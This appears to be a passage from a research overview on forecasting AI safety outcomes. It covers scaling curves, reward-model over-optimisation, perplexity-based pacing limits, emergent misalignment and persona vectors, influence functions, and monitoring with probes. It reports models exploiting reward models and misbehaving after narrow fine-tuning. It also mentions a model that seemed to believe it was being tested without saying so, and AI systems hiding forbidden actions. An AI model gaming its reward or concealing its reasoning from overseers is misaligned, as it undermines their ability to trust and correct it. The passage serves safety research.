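A total can bend although every part of it follows a perfect power law. This matters for the effort of safety training, because the total effort is a sum over several risks, and Canale found that the exponent differs between risks. If part r of the total grows as a_r N^(α_r), the exponent of the total at any size N is the average of the parts' exponents, weighted by each part's current share w_r:

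α(N) = Σ w_r α_r

Canale proves that this local exponent rises with the logarithm of size at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents:

dα/d(ln N) = Σ w_r (α_r − α)²

A variance can't be negative, so the local exponent never falls, and it stays constant only if all the parts have the same exponent. If the exponents differ, the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total as N grows, so a single power law fitted to small models always predicts too little for larger ones.

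Suppose the total effort is B = 10N^0.5 + 0.1N^1.2, and a developer has measured it at sizes from N = 1 to N = 100. A power law through the two end values has an exponent of about 0.55.

| N | True B | Share from the faster part | Slope since the previous row | Prediction of the fitted power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 1% | – | 10.1 |
| 10 | 33.2 | 5% | 0.52 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 125 | 20% | 0.58 | 125 |
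| 1,000 | 714 | 56% | 0.76 | 440 |
| 10,000 | about 7,300 | 86% | 1.01 | about 1,550 |

At N = 10,000 the prediction is too low by a factor of nearly five. The developer would also conclude that effort grows much more slowly than model size, although at that point it grows slightly faster.

The slope rises from 0.52 to 0.58 within the fitted range, which is a warning of this break, but measurement error can easily hide it. If each measurement has a random error of 10%, the difference between the two slopes has a standard deviation of about 0.11, nearly twice the real difference. With errors of 2%, the standard deviation is about 0.02 and the rise would be fairly clear. Even then, the slope is a poor guide to how large the eventual error will be. The exact local exponent at N = 100 is 0.64, and extending the curve from there at that slope gives about 2,400 at N = 10,000, a third of the true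 value.

Measuring the parts separately solves the problem, but only for risks that the developer knows about. A developer who recorded the effort for each risk would find two straight lines on logarithmic axes, with exponents of 0.5 and 1.2, and could add the two forecasts to get about 7,300. In a toy model with made-up constants, Canale shows that a fit to small models gives an exponent of 0.91, while the fastest-growing risk that the developer was correcting has an exponent of 1.15. A risk that nobody had detected, and so was missing from the data, has an exponent of 1.30.

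The same mathematics applies to falling curves, where the slowest-shrinking part takes over and large models improve less than a fit to small ones predicts. Similarly, Bi and Calhoun found that the most redundant part of a data mixture eventually sets the exponent for the whole. Canale notes that the result assumes every part keeps following its own power law. If a risk levels off or disappears in large models, a fit to small ones can instead overestimate the effort needed.

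### Optimising the plotted quantity

Some relations break because somebody starts to act on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a language model to score well on a reward model, which has been trained to predict which answers people will prefer. At first, both the reward model's scores and people's ratings of the answers rise. With more training, the scores keep rising, but people's ratings level off and then fall, because the language model has learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

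Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2022 that this failure follows a curve of its own. Since human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised against a small one and measured the gold score. They expressed the amount of optimisation as d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they started. The change in the gold score was

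R(d) = d(α − βd) when the developer generates several answers and keeps the one that the reward model prefers

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) when the developer uses reinforcement learning

The constants α and β differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with reward model size. According to Canale, larger reward models led to higher gold scores, while language model size made little difference across the two sizes tested.

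With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first equation gives a gold score that peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and returns to zero at d = 10. The reward model's own score rises throughout, so plotting it would give no warning. The gold score does give a warning, because it rises by 0.9 over the first unit of d but by only 0.7 over the second. A developer who knew the form of the equation could calculate both constants from the gold scores at d = 1 and d = 2, and stop at d = 5. But the estimate would be sensitive to small measurement errors. If the first score were measured as 0.85 instead of 0.90, the calculated peak would move from d = 5 to d = 9, where the true gold score has fallen to 0.9.

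Later work found a similar problem with methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Canale reports that, with these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters suffered less from over-optimisation than one with 1 billion. But Canale also cites a study in which more capable agents often exploited badly specified rewards, scoring higher on the stated reward and lower on the true goal, sometimes after an abrupt change in behaviour. Greater capability therefore doesn't reliably make the problem better or worse, and a smooth curve like Gao's would fail to predict an abrupt change.

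### Perplexity as a speed limit

A dispute in late 2026 raises the same problem for pretraining loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures with a proposal that AI developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called on 30 November for agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with perplexity as a suggested measure.

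Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

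Loss does not capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan used scores from Anthropic's composite measure of capability, which are reported in 凤凰网科技's Chinese news article *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1, which had much more reinforcement learning, scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have applied to GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model.

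The second drawback is that a developer could change its training to make the measured loss worse without making the model less capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be very capable, but it assigns zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text is infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick but might find it harder to judge a new tokenizer or an unusual choice of training data.

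Kaplan's third objection is that developers under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. The objection resembles the Lucas critique, since the relation between loss and capability comes from a period when nobody had a reason to keep the loss high.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much capability can grow without better pretraining, using reasoning models with published parameters. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best of these models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. But the estimate comes from years without a cap. If developers responded to one as Kaplan expects, capability at a fixed perplexity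 would probably rise faster than it has so far.

A limit could still be useful despite these objections. Pachocki's essay had already listed the neglect of later training and the problem of comparing companies among the limit's difficulties. Larsen and colleagues mostly support the proposal, because even a partial slowdown would gain time and the signatories could amend the rules as loopholes appeared. They worry more that improvements in training methods would build up unused under the limit and allow a sudden jump in capability once somebody lifted or broke it. A curve of past capability against loss would give no warning of that jump.

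A second measurement could reveal the gap while it was opening, as the gold score does for a reward model. Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If capability kept rising while the loss stayed at the limit, regulators and other developers would see that the loss no longer tracked capability. These measurements would provide a warning only if they were harder to distort than the loss.

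### Checking a fit before using it

The most useful check is to leave out the largest runs, fit the curve to the rest, and see how well it predicts the ones left out. Leaving out runs at random is much less informative, because the fit will still include runs of similar size to most of them. For example, in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) fitted power laws to the error rate of an image classifier trained on up to 500 million examples. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 matched the data almost equally well. The best fit was −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for runs with one to two billion examples.

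One reason fitted curves break is that a learning curve often has three stages: performance little better than guessing, then rapid improvement, then a power law. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues found that an ordinary power law with a constant added extrapolated accurately only when all the fitted data came from the last stage. A quick test is to drop the smallest runs and fit again. If the exponent changes a lot, those runs probably belong to an earlier stage.

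In the safety-effort example, a developer who fitted the values at N = 1 and N = 10 would predict 109 at N = 100, where the true value is 125. This 13% error is larger than most measurement errors, and it shows that the curve is already bending upwards. But an accurate prediction would only have supported extrapolating about tenfold. A developer with runs from N = 1 to N = 100 can test a tenfold jump, while a model at N = 10,000 is a hundredfold jump from the largest run.

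Residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted curve, can reveal a bend that the overall fit hides. The best straight line through the three logarithms at N = 1, 10 and 100 accounts for 99.9% of their variation, yet the measurements are 2% above the line at N = 1, 4% below it at N = 10 and 2% above it at N = 100. Random errors would sometimes produce that pattern with three sizes, but rarely with eight or ten. Lourie and colleagues recommend plotting the results and checking the residuals for each task and set-up, because a clean curve in one experiment does not guarantee a clean curve in the next.

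Comparing the slopes between neighbouring sizes uses the same information more directly. Canale recommends reporting the slope between the largest sizes alongside the overall exponent. A steadily rising slope suggests a sum of power laws, while a falling slope, or one that changes sign, suggests a limit or a reversal. These comparisons need precise data. With five sizes spread over a hundredfold range, each measurement must be accurate to about 11% to estimate even the overall exponent to within 0.1, and individual slopes are less certain than that.

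Finally, a developer can fit several different equations and compare their forecasts. In the example, a straight line through the first and last points on logarithmic axes predicts about 1,550 at N = 10,000, and a parabola through all three points predicts about 2,700. The disagreement is a good reason not to set a budget from either forecast, but the true value, about 7,300, is far above both. The spread between forecasts is only a lower limit on the uncertainty, because all the equations may leave out the same factor.

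## Does mechanistic interpretability answer the same questions better?

A fitted curve can forecast only outcomes that someone has decided to measure. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in reply to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Even a perfect curve for the amount of insecure code the model wrote would have given a developer no warning of these other behaviors.

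The number of insecure examples was also too coarse an input. When Betley and colleagues presented nearly the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. A curve that plots misbehaviour against the amount of insecure code would give the same forecast for both data sets. The size of the effect also depended on the test. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites misbehaviour rates of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a preregistered set of 48.

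Once researchers knew about the effect, they could measure it like any other behaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). All eight caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than absurd ones. When they mixed right and wrong answers, the result depended on the fraction of wrong ones, a relationship that a curve could describe. Training on 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

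Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by testing models' behaviour and only then looked inside the models, so they did not predict it with interpretability either. But an explanation of what happens inside the models might help to forecast the next case, if it shows why training on bad code and training on bad medical advice have the same effect.

### Persona features and persona vectors

The leading explanation is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad answers makes it act more like a malicious one in general. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature corresponds to a direction in activation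 space, and many match a recognisable theme.

Researchers measured how much more active each of 2.1 million features became after fine-tuning on wrong advice, and kept 1,000 candidates. They then steered the original model by adding each candidate's direction to its activations. Ten features had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

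The steering test is essential because a large change in a feature does not show that the feature matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes four models that gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time after similar fine-tuning. The majority of the features that rose or fell most concerned things such as conversation structure or particular tokens, with no obvious link to safety.

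A persona vector is a simpler tool that doesn't need a dictionary of features. Chen and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 paper *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to compute one for a trait such as evil:

1. Write some instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
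3. Have a second model score the answers, and keep those that are coherent and express the intended character.
4. Average the activations at one layer over the words of each answer, then over all the answers in each group.
5. Subtract the average for the harmless answers from the average for the evil ones.

The result is v = h₊ − h₋, where h₊ and h₋ are the two averages. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 6) for evil answers and (2, 2) for harmless ones. The vector is then (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) after dividing by its length of 5. An answer's position along this direction, called its projection, is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The layers in the model that Nadaf studied have 5,120 numbers each.

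### Forecasting a fine-tuning run from its data

Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to find training data that would give a model an unwanted trait. Their method compares each answer in the data with the answer that the model would have given by itself. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the formula:

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the question, y is the answer in the training data and y′ is the model's own answer. The activations for each answer are a(x, y) and a(x, y′). In the two-number example, suppose the training answer has activations of (4, 5) and the model's own answer has (3, 3). Their projections are 6.4 and 4.2, so the difference is 2.2. We subtract the projection of the model's own answer because training on an example that resembles what the model already does will change it very little.

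To turn this into a forecast, a developer averages the difference over a data set and relates that average to the change in the trait after training. Suppose that in past fine-tuning runs, each extra unit of average difference raised the model's evil score by 10 points out of 100. A new data set with an average of 2.2 should raise it by about 22 points. The developer can make this forecast before training on the new data, but needs the earlier runs to find the slope of 10.

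This is another fitted line, with an internal quantity on its horizontal axis. It has no term for the learning rate or the number of passes through the data. The developer computes the projection difference before training starts, so it is the same for one pass as for five, even though five would probably change the model more. The slope therefore holds only for training recipes similar to the one used to fit it. A developer who wants to know how many safety examples are enough would still need a curve or an experiment.

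*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the link between the evil vector and behaviour. In versions of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on health questions, data that moved the activations further along the vector led to more evil behaviour. However, the researchers measured this movement by comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, so they could not have used it to predict the behaviour before fine-tuning.

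Nadaf tested a forecast that uses only the first step of training. For each of a range of unrelated questions, Nadaf wrote M for the log probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. The first-step reading is

R = ∇M · u

where u is the direction in which the first step of fine-tuning would move the parameters. A positive R means that the step makes the misaligned answer relatively more likely. The calculation resembles the alignment term that explained why small learning rates rank data sets well.

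Across groups of questions, the correlation between R and the later change in M was 0.77 to 0.80, so R accounted for about 60% of the variation. The slope was almost the same after 20 training steps as after 375. The correlation is impressive for a measurement made before any training, but R mostly predicted which questions M would change on, regardless of the training data. Training on either insecure code or the harmless educational version raised M on average.

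A developer choosing between data sets needs a different forecast, and the evidence for that one is weak. Insecure code had a larger first-step effect than the same code with an educational framing, but the difference was only about 7% of the effect they shared. Ordinary friendly chat scored 0.0233 on a scale-free version of the measure and insecure code scored 0.0192, so chat looked more dangerous. The models trained on insecure code later gave misaligned answers in free conversation 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. The order that Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o did not appear in this 14-billion-parameter model.

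### A mechanism or a better-chosen predictor?

A persona vector would be part of a mechanism if changing the activity along it changed behaviour, as the explanation implies. Nadaf tested this both ways, using a small set of directions called a persona subspace. To find it, Nadaf had the model read the same answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were the same, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. The subspaces from four unrelated subjects overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

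Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because Nadaf changed the activations directly and the model's behaviour changed as a result.

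The account is still incomplete. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the experiment does not show how to keep the intended lesson while blocking the unwanted one. All the results come from one model. The explanation also gives little basis for predicting how far a particular data set will move the model along the persona direction, so a developer who needs that forecast has only the fitted line to use.

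That line could fail because the average projection difference has no term for the number of subjects. Nadaf also found that a fixed amount of bad data spread across four subjects caused more broad misalignment than the separate effects would suggest. The idea of a persona makes this less surprising, since bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad adviser than bad advice on one. So the internal account can suggest a missing input even when it can't supply the constant.

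The projection difference is therefore best thought of as a better-chosen predictor with a partial mechanism behind it. The mechanism gives a developer some reason to expect a line fitted on medicine and law to hold for an unfamiliar subject, such as car maintenance. The slope still needs the same invariance tests as any other fitted constant.

### From a behaviour back to its training examples

Developers also ask the question in reverse: which examples caused a behaviour, and would the model have behaved better without them? The direct answer is to remove some examples, retrain and test again, but there are too many possible subsets to try. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. For a behaviour φ, the influence of a training example z is

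influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and ∇φ is how the behaviour changes as the parameters change. H is the Hessian (the curvature) of the training loss, so H⁻¹ accounts for how much a parameter change would raise the loss on the rest of the data. With a single parameter, suppose ∇φ is 2, H is 4 and ∇L(z) is −3. The influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, so giving the example slightly more weight strengthens the behaviour. Doubling the curvature would halve the influence.

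The formula gives the slope at the current recipe, so it is exact only for very small changes in weight. Removing a tenth of the data is a much larger change. Kowal and colleagues list other problems from earlier studies. The examples with the highest influence scores often just share words with the test question, and a simple word-matching search sometimes finds the source of a fact at least as well. In language models, a large influence score can correspond to almost no change in behaviour.

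Concept Influence tries to avoid the word-matching problem by calculating each example's influence on activity along a persona vector or another internal direction, rather than on one particular answer. Kowal and colleagues also show that the formula reduces approximately to the projection difference, which takes less compute, if we ignore the Hessian and the way parameter changes spread between examples.

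They tested the methods by retraining. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four data sets, each half harmless and half flawed, with flaws such as insecure code, bad medical advice or mistakes in maths. They ranked the examples by each method, removed the highest-ranked ones, trained again and measured how evil the new model was. Concept Influence did best on all four data sets, and the cheaper methods often matched ordinary influence functions. These are the times for 1,000 training examples:

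| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Projection of the training answer alone | 57 seconds |

Kowal and colleagues made the change and retrained, so their result is better evidence for a "what if" claim than most fitted curves provide. But finding flawed examples is easier when they make up half the data. Suppose a filter catches 90% of flawed examples and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If half of 10,000 examples are flawed, it flags 4,750, of which 95% are flawed. If 100 are flawed, it flags 585, of which only 15% are flawed. Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on a real data set for training assistants, where the fastest ones remained competitive, so the approach isn't limited to artificial mixtures.

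### Do the vectors last through training?

A persona vector is extracted from one model at one point in its training. If the direction changed completely at each stage, a vector from a pretrained model would be useless for planning the later stages. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether vectors stay usable across stages, using 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining. They could extract usable vectors after 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors could still steer the finished chat model.

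The directions did move during pretraining, and the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity closer to 0, so even the earliest vectors contain some of the right information. The traits also developed at different times. The vector for evil reached full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour still barely worked at the end of pretraining. The main results were similar in Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with a different training recipe.

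A fitted relation may not carry over as well as a direction does. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted models to answer as particular kinds of people. They measured how 57 attributes, such as age or tolerance for risk, changed the answers of seven pairs of models before and after further training. In OLMo-3, the first stage of fine-tuning strengthened most of these effects but weakened those of gender.

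Zhou and colleagues then used the pattern of changes in one pair of models to predict the changes in another, allowing for a difference in overall strength. In 40 of 42 tests, this did worse than multiplying every effect by the same number. They describe persona effects as "predictable without being portable". They measured answers rather than activations, so the result applies only indirectly to persona vectors, but it is a good reason to refit the slope for each new model instead of reusing one from another model.

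### Finding a fact is not the same as knowing where to edit it

Interpretability researchers often assume that if they know where a model stores something, they know where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, which scrambles the model's representation of the fact's subject and then restores the original activations at one part of the network.

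For example, a model may give "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% as the location of the Space Needle, and 0.1% after the scrambling. If restoring the activations in a group of neighboring layers raises the probability to 50%, that recovers 54% of the lost probability. A high percentage suggests that information about the fact passes through those layers.

Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at different layers, changing the model's parameters to make it give a new, false answer. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best where the tracing effect was largest. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at the layer researchers usually edited, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Edits at the usual layer had an average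 success score of 99%, even for facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere.

They next tried four other kinds of edit. One closely matched the tracing procedure by making the model give the correct answer despite a scrambled subject. For that edit, the tracing results were somewhat related to success, but a developer would still have done better to ignore them and always edit the same early-to-middle layers.

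Nadaf found a similar gap for personas. Removing the persona subspace from the activations during fine-tuning prevented misalignment, but removing it from the parameter updates had no effect. Three attempts to edit the subspace out of a finished model also failed. An internal finding that is useful for one intervention can therefore fail for others, so, like a fitted curve, it needs testing on the particular change a developer plans to make.

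### Readable patterns without a cause

Interpretability tools can also find convincing patterns where there is nothing to explain. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistical methods reported brain activity related to emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are still random. They recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives, as statisticians test hypotheses.

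Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, did this for models that reason through a series of internal vectors instead of written steps. Earlier researchers had found that one such model, Coconut, appeared to explore several paths through a puzzle at once and gradually settle on the right one. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model in the same stages but without the feedback from one vector to the next that supposedly made this search possible, and it showed the same pattern.

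They also removed the internal vectors to see whether Coconut needed them. Its accuracy hardly changed on the puzzles, from 98.0% to 97.8%, but fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on arithmetic. The vectors therefore mattered little on the puzzles, despite the readable pattern there. These were small models based on GPT-2, but both checks, a matched control and a direct intervention, can be used on models of any size. The persona results are stronger than most by this standard, because Wang and colleagues and Nadaf both intervened on what they had found.

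### Internal methods against behavioural ones

Even a genuine cause may not be the most useful thing to act on. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared a behavioural safety method with three internal ones, using the same models and matched training data. The behavioural method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The internal methods were three ways of steering activations. The table shows the average success rate of one jailbreak, an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards, before and after further fine-tuning on harmless data.

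| Method | Before further fine-tuning | After further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 73.5% |
| DPO | 2.7% | 43.6% |
| Best steering method | 30.8% | 60.2% |
| Other two steering methods | 40.7% and 40.9% | 73.9% and 73.5% |

DPO was clearly better, and it kept improving with more data. Two of the steering methods gained little from extra examples, although the best steering method could match or beat DPO when there were only a few high-quality examples.

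Internal methods were more useful for monitoring. The best text monitors, which read a model's answers, scored a safe answer as riskier than a harmful one about 0.4% of the time. Probes, which read the activations, did so 1.8% to 3.5% of the time but took far less computing. The two approaches also worked well together. After harmless fine-tuning had weakened a DPO-trained model, using a probe to block suspicious answers cut the average jailbreak success rate from 50.0% to 4.2%.

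### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that over the previous year it had moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

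Lindsey gives several reasons. Fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, while safety teams already need help with problems in current models. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their answers and written reasoning may reveal less about what they are doing. And after AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" and why they made their decisions.

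Anthropic had already developed a tool for such investigations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in ordinary language and another to reconstruct them from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must contain much of the original information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough yet to be the main defence against misbehaviour.

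Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A developer choosing a training recipe today can't count on having a full explanation, though neither decision shows that one is impossible. The tools that both teams now favour are more useful for examining an existing model than for predicting a future one.

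### Curves, interpretability and experiments compared

In a direct experiment, researchers train with and without the change and compare the results. They judge the other two approaches against this one, but it is often the most expensive of the three.

| | Fitted curve | Mechanistic interpretability | Direct experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers best | How will a known outcome change with an input that past runs varied? | What inside this model drives a behaviour, and which data encourage it? | What does this change do to this recipe? |
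| Need for a trained model | Past runs, but not the model being planned | The model itself; for a fine-tuning forecast, the version before fine-tuning | Models trained with and without the change |
| Reach across scale | Up to 300 times the compute for Delphi's loss; much less reliable for many behaviours | Vectors can last through later training, but each new model needs its own | Only the size tested, unless repeated at several sizes |
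| Tested accuracy | Within 0.2% for the largest Delphi run; only 39% of tasks in one review followed a predictable trend | Correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across questions in Nadaf's forecast, with little power to separate data sets | Limited mainly by chance differences between runs and by the quality of the test |
| Cost | Often dozens or hundreds of small runs | Minutes to screen 1,000 examples once a vector exists; far more to build a feature dictionary | Low for most fine-tuning; prohibitive for the largest pretraining runs |

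Researchers have directly compared methods for some of these uses. Guan and colleagues compared internal and behavioural methods for controlling and monitoring models, and Kowal and colleagues used retraining to judge several ways of finding harmful examples. For ranking pretraining data, the closest comparison is in the learning-rate experiments. Gradient alignment inside a small model remained a good guide at higher learning rates, but the model's loss did not. Gradient alignment is an internal measurement, although it does not identify any concept a person could recognise.

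None of these studies compared a behaviour curve with a persona vector as forecasts of the same new fine-tuning run. Researchers could do this with fairly modest resources by fine-tuning a model on 20 data sets, fitting both kinds of forecast to 15 of them and predicting the change in behaviour for the other five. They should also test a simpler forecast, in which another model reads the training answers and scores how harmful they are. If that score predicted the outcome equally well, a developer choosing fine-tuning data would have little reason to look at activations.

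## How good must a forecast be before a decision rests on it?

A forecast is good enough to act on when acting on it has a better expected result than the alternatives. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the forecast's accuracy. Suppose a developer's curve predicts that a new mix of safety data would cut harmful answers by 2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the forecast's error) of 3 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, the new mix has about a 75% chance of helping at all.

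### Expected value and unequal costs

The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Here the developer needs two averages. The first is the average improvement, counting every case where the mix does harm as zero. For a predicted improvement μ with standard error σ, it is

average improvement = μ × Φ(μ/σ) + σ × φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. With μ = 2 and σ = 3, the average improvement is 2.453 points. The average worsening, counting every improvement as zero, is 0.453 points. The difference between them is the predicted 2 points.

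Suppose a point of worsening counts k times as much as a point of improvement, perhaps because users and regulators punish a release that is less safe than the last one. Then

value of adopting = 2.453 − k × 0.453

If k is 3, adopting the mix is worth about 1.1 points of improvement. If k is 6, it is worth about −0.3 points, so the developer should keep the old mix. The two choices are equally good when k is about 5.4.

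How accurate a forecast must be depends on how much more a worsening counts than an equal improvement. With a predicted improvement of 2 points, the standard error must be below about 4.6 points if worsening counts three times as much, and below about 2.8 if it counts six times as much. If the two count equally, the developer should choose the mix with the better forecast, whatever the standard error.

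The usual test of statistical significance is a poor guide here. It requires an estimate to be about two standard errors from zero, and this one is only two-thirds of a standard error away. A developer who adopted new mixes only when they passed that test would be acting as if worsening counted about 200 times as much as improvement. That weighting might be right for a model that could help someone build a weapon, but the developer should choose it deliberately.

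### What further evidence is worth

The developer could wait for more evidence before deciding. That evidence is useful only if it could change the decision, so its value depends on what the developer would do without it.

If k is 3, the developer would adopt the new mix. Perfect knowledge of its effect would let them avoid it in the 25% of cases where it does harm, which is worth 3 × 0.453, or about 1.4. If k is 6, the developer would keep the old mix, and perfect knowledge would let them adopt the new one whenever it helps, which is worth about 2.5. No test run or interpretability study can be worth more than perfect knowledge for this decision.

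Real evidence is imperfect. The table shows what several kinds would add, assuming that their errors are independent of the curve's.

| Further evidence | Value if k = 3 | Value if k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger test run with a standard error of 3 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| Larger test run with a standard error of 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Interpretability study that gets the direction right 60% of the time | 0 | 0.4 |
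| Interpretability study that gets the direction right 80% of the time | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Perfect knowledge | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The zero arises because, when k is 3, a study that is right only 60% of the time can't change the decision. Even if it indicated that the mix was harmful, adopting the mix would still have a positive expected value. A study has to be right more than about 64% of the time to have any value in that case.

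To compare these values with the cost of a study, the developer has to decide how much cutting harmful answers by one point is worth. At $100,000 per point, the better test run is worth about $120,000 when k is 3 and $220,000 when k is 6. A test on a small model would be worth less than the table suggests if it has the same faults as the curve, for instance if both miss an effect that appears only at full size.

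Gathering evidence also takes time. The Marin team faced this problem in 2026 with its largest model, which has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for any one token. The team had 768 processors and a December deadline. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a weekly choice between launching at once and spending another week making the training code more efficient. The schedule allowed about 80 days for training. Another week of tuning would have left about 73, so the code would have had to do about 10% more useful work per day to make up for the delay. The team also considered how much it could improve efficiency after the launch, which made waiting less attractive.

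A developer can test a change to pretraining during the large run itself. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that researchers can generally estimate a model's final loss about a third of the way through training. The study used 485 pretrained models and more than 1,000 fitted laws, according to MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*. A developer who stopped a disappointing run at that point would save about two-thirds of its cost. This works for loss, but a developer can't measure how often the final model gives harmful answers until after safety fine-tuning.

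### Changes that can be undone

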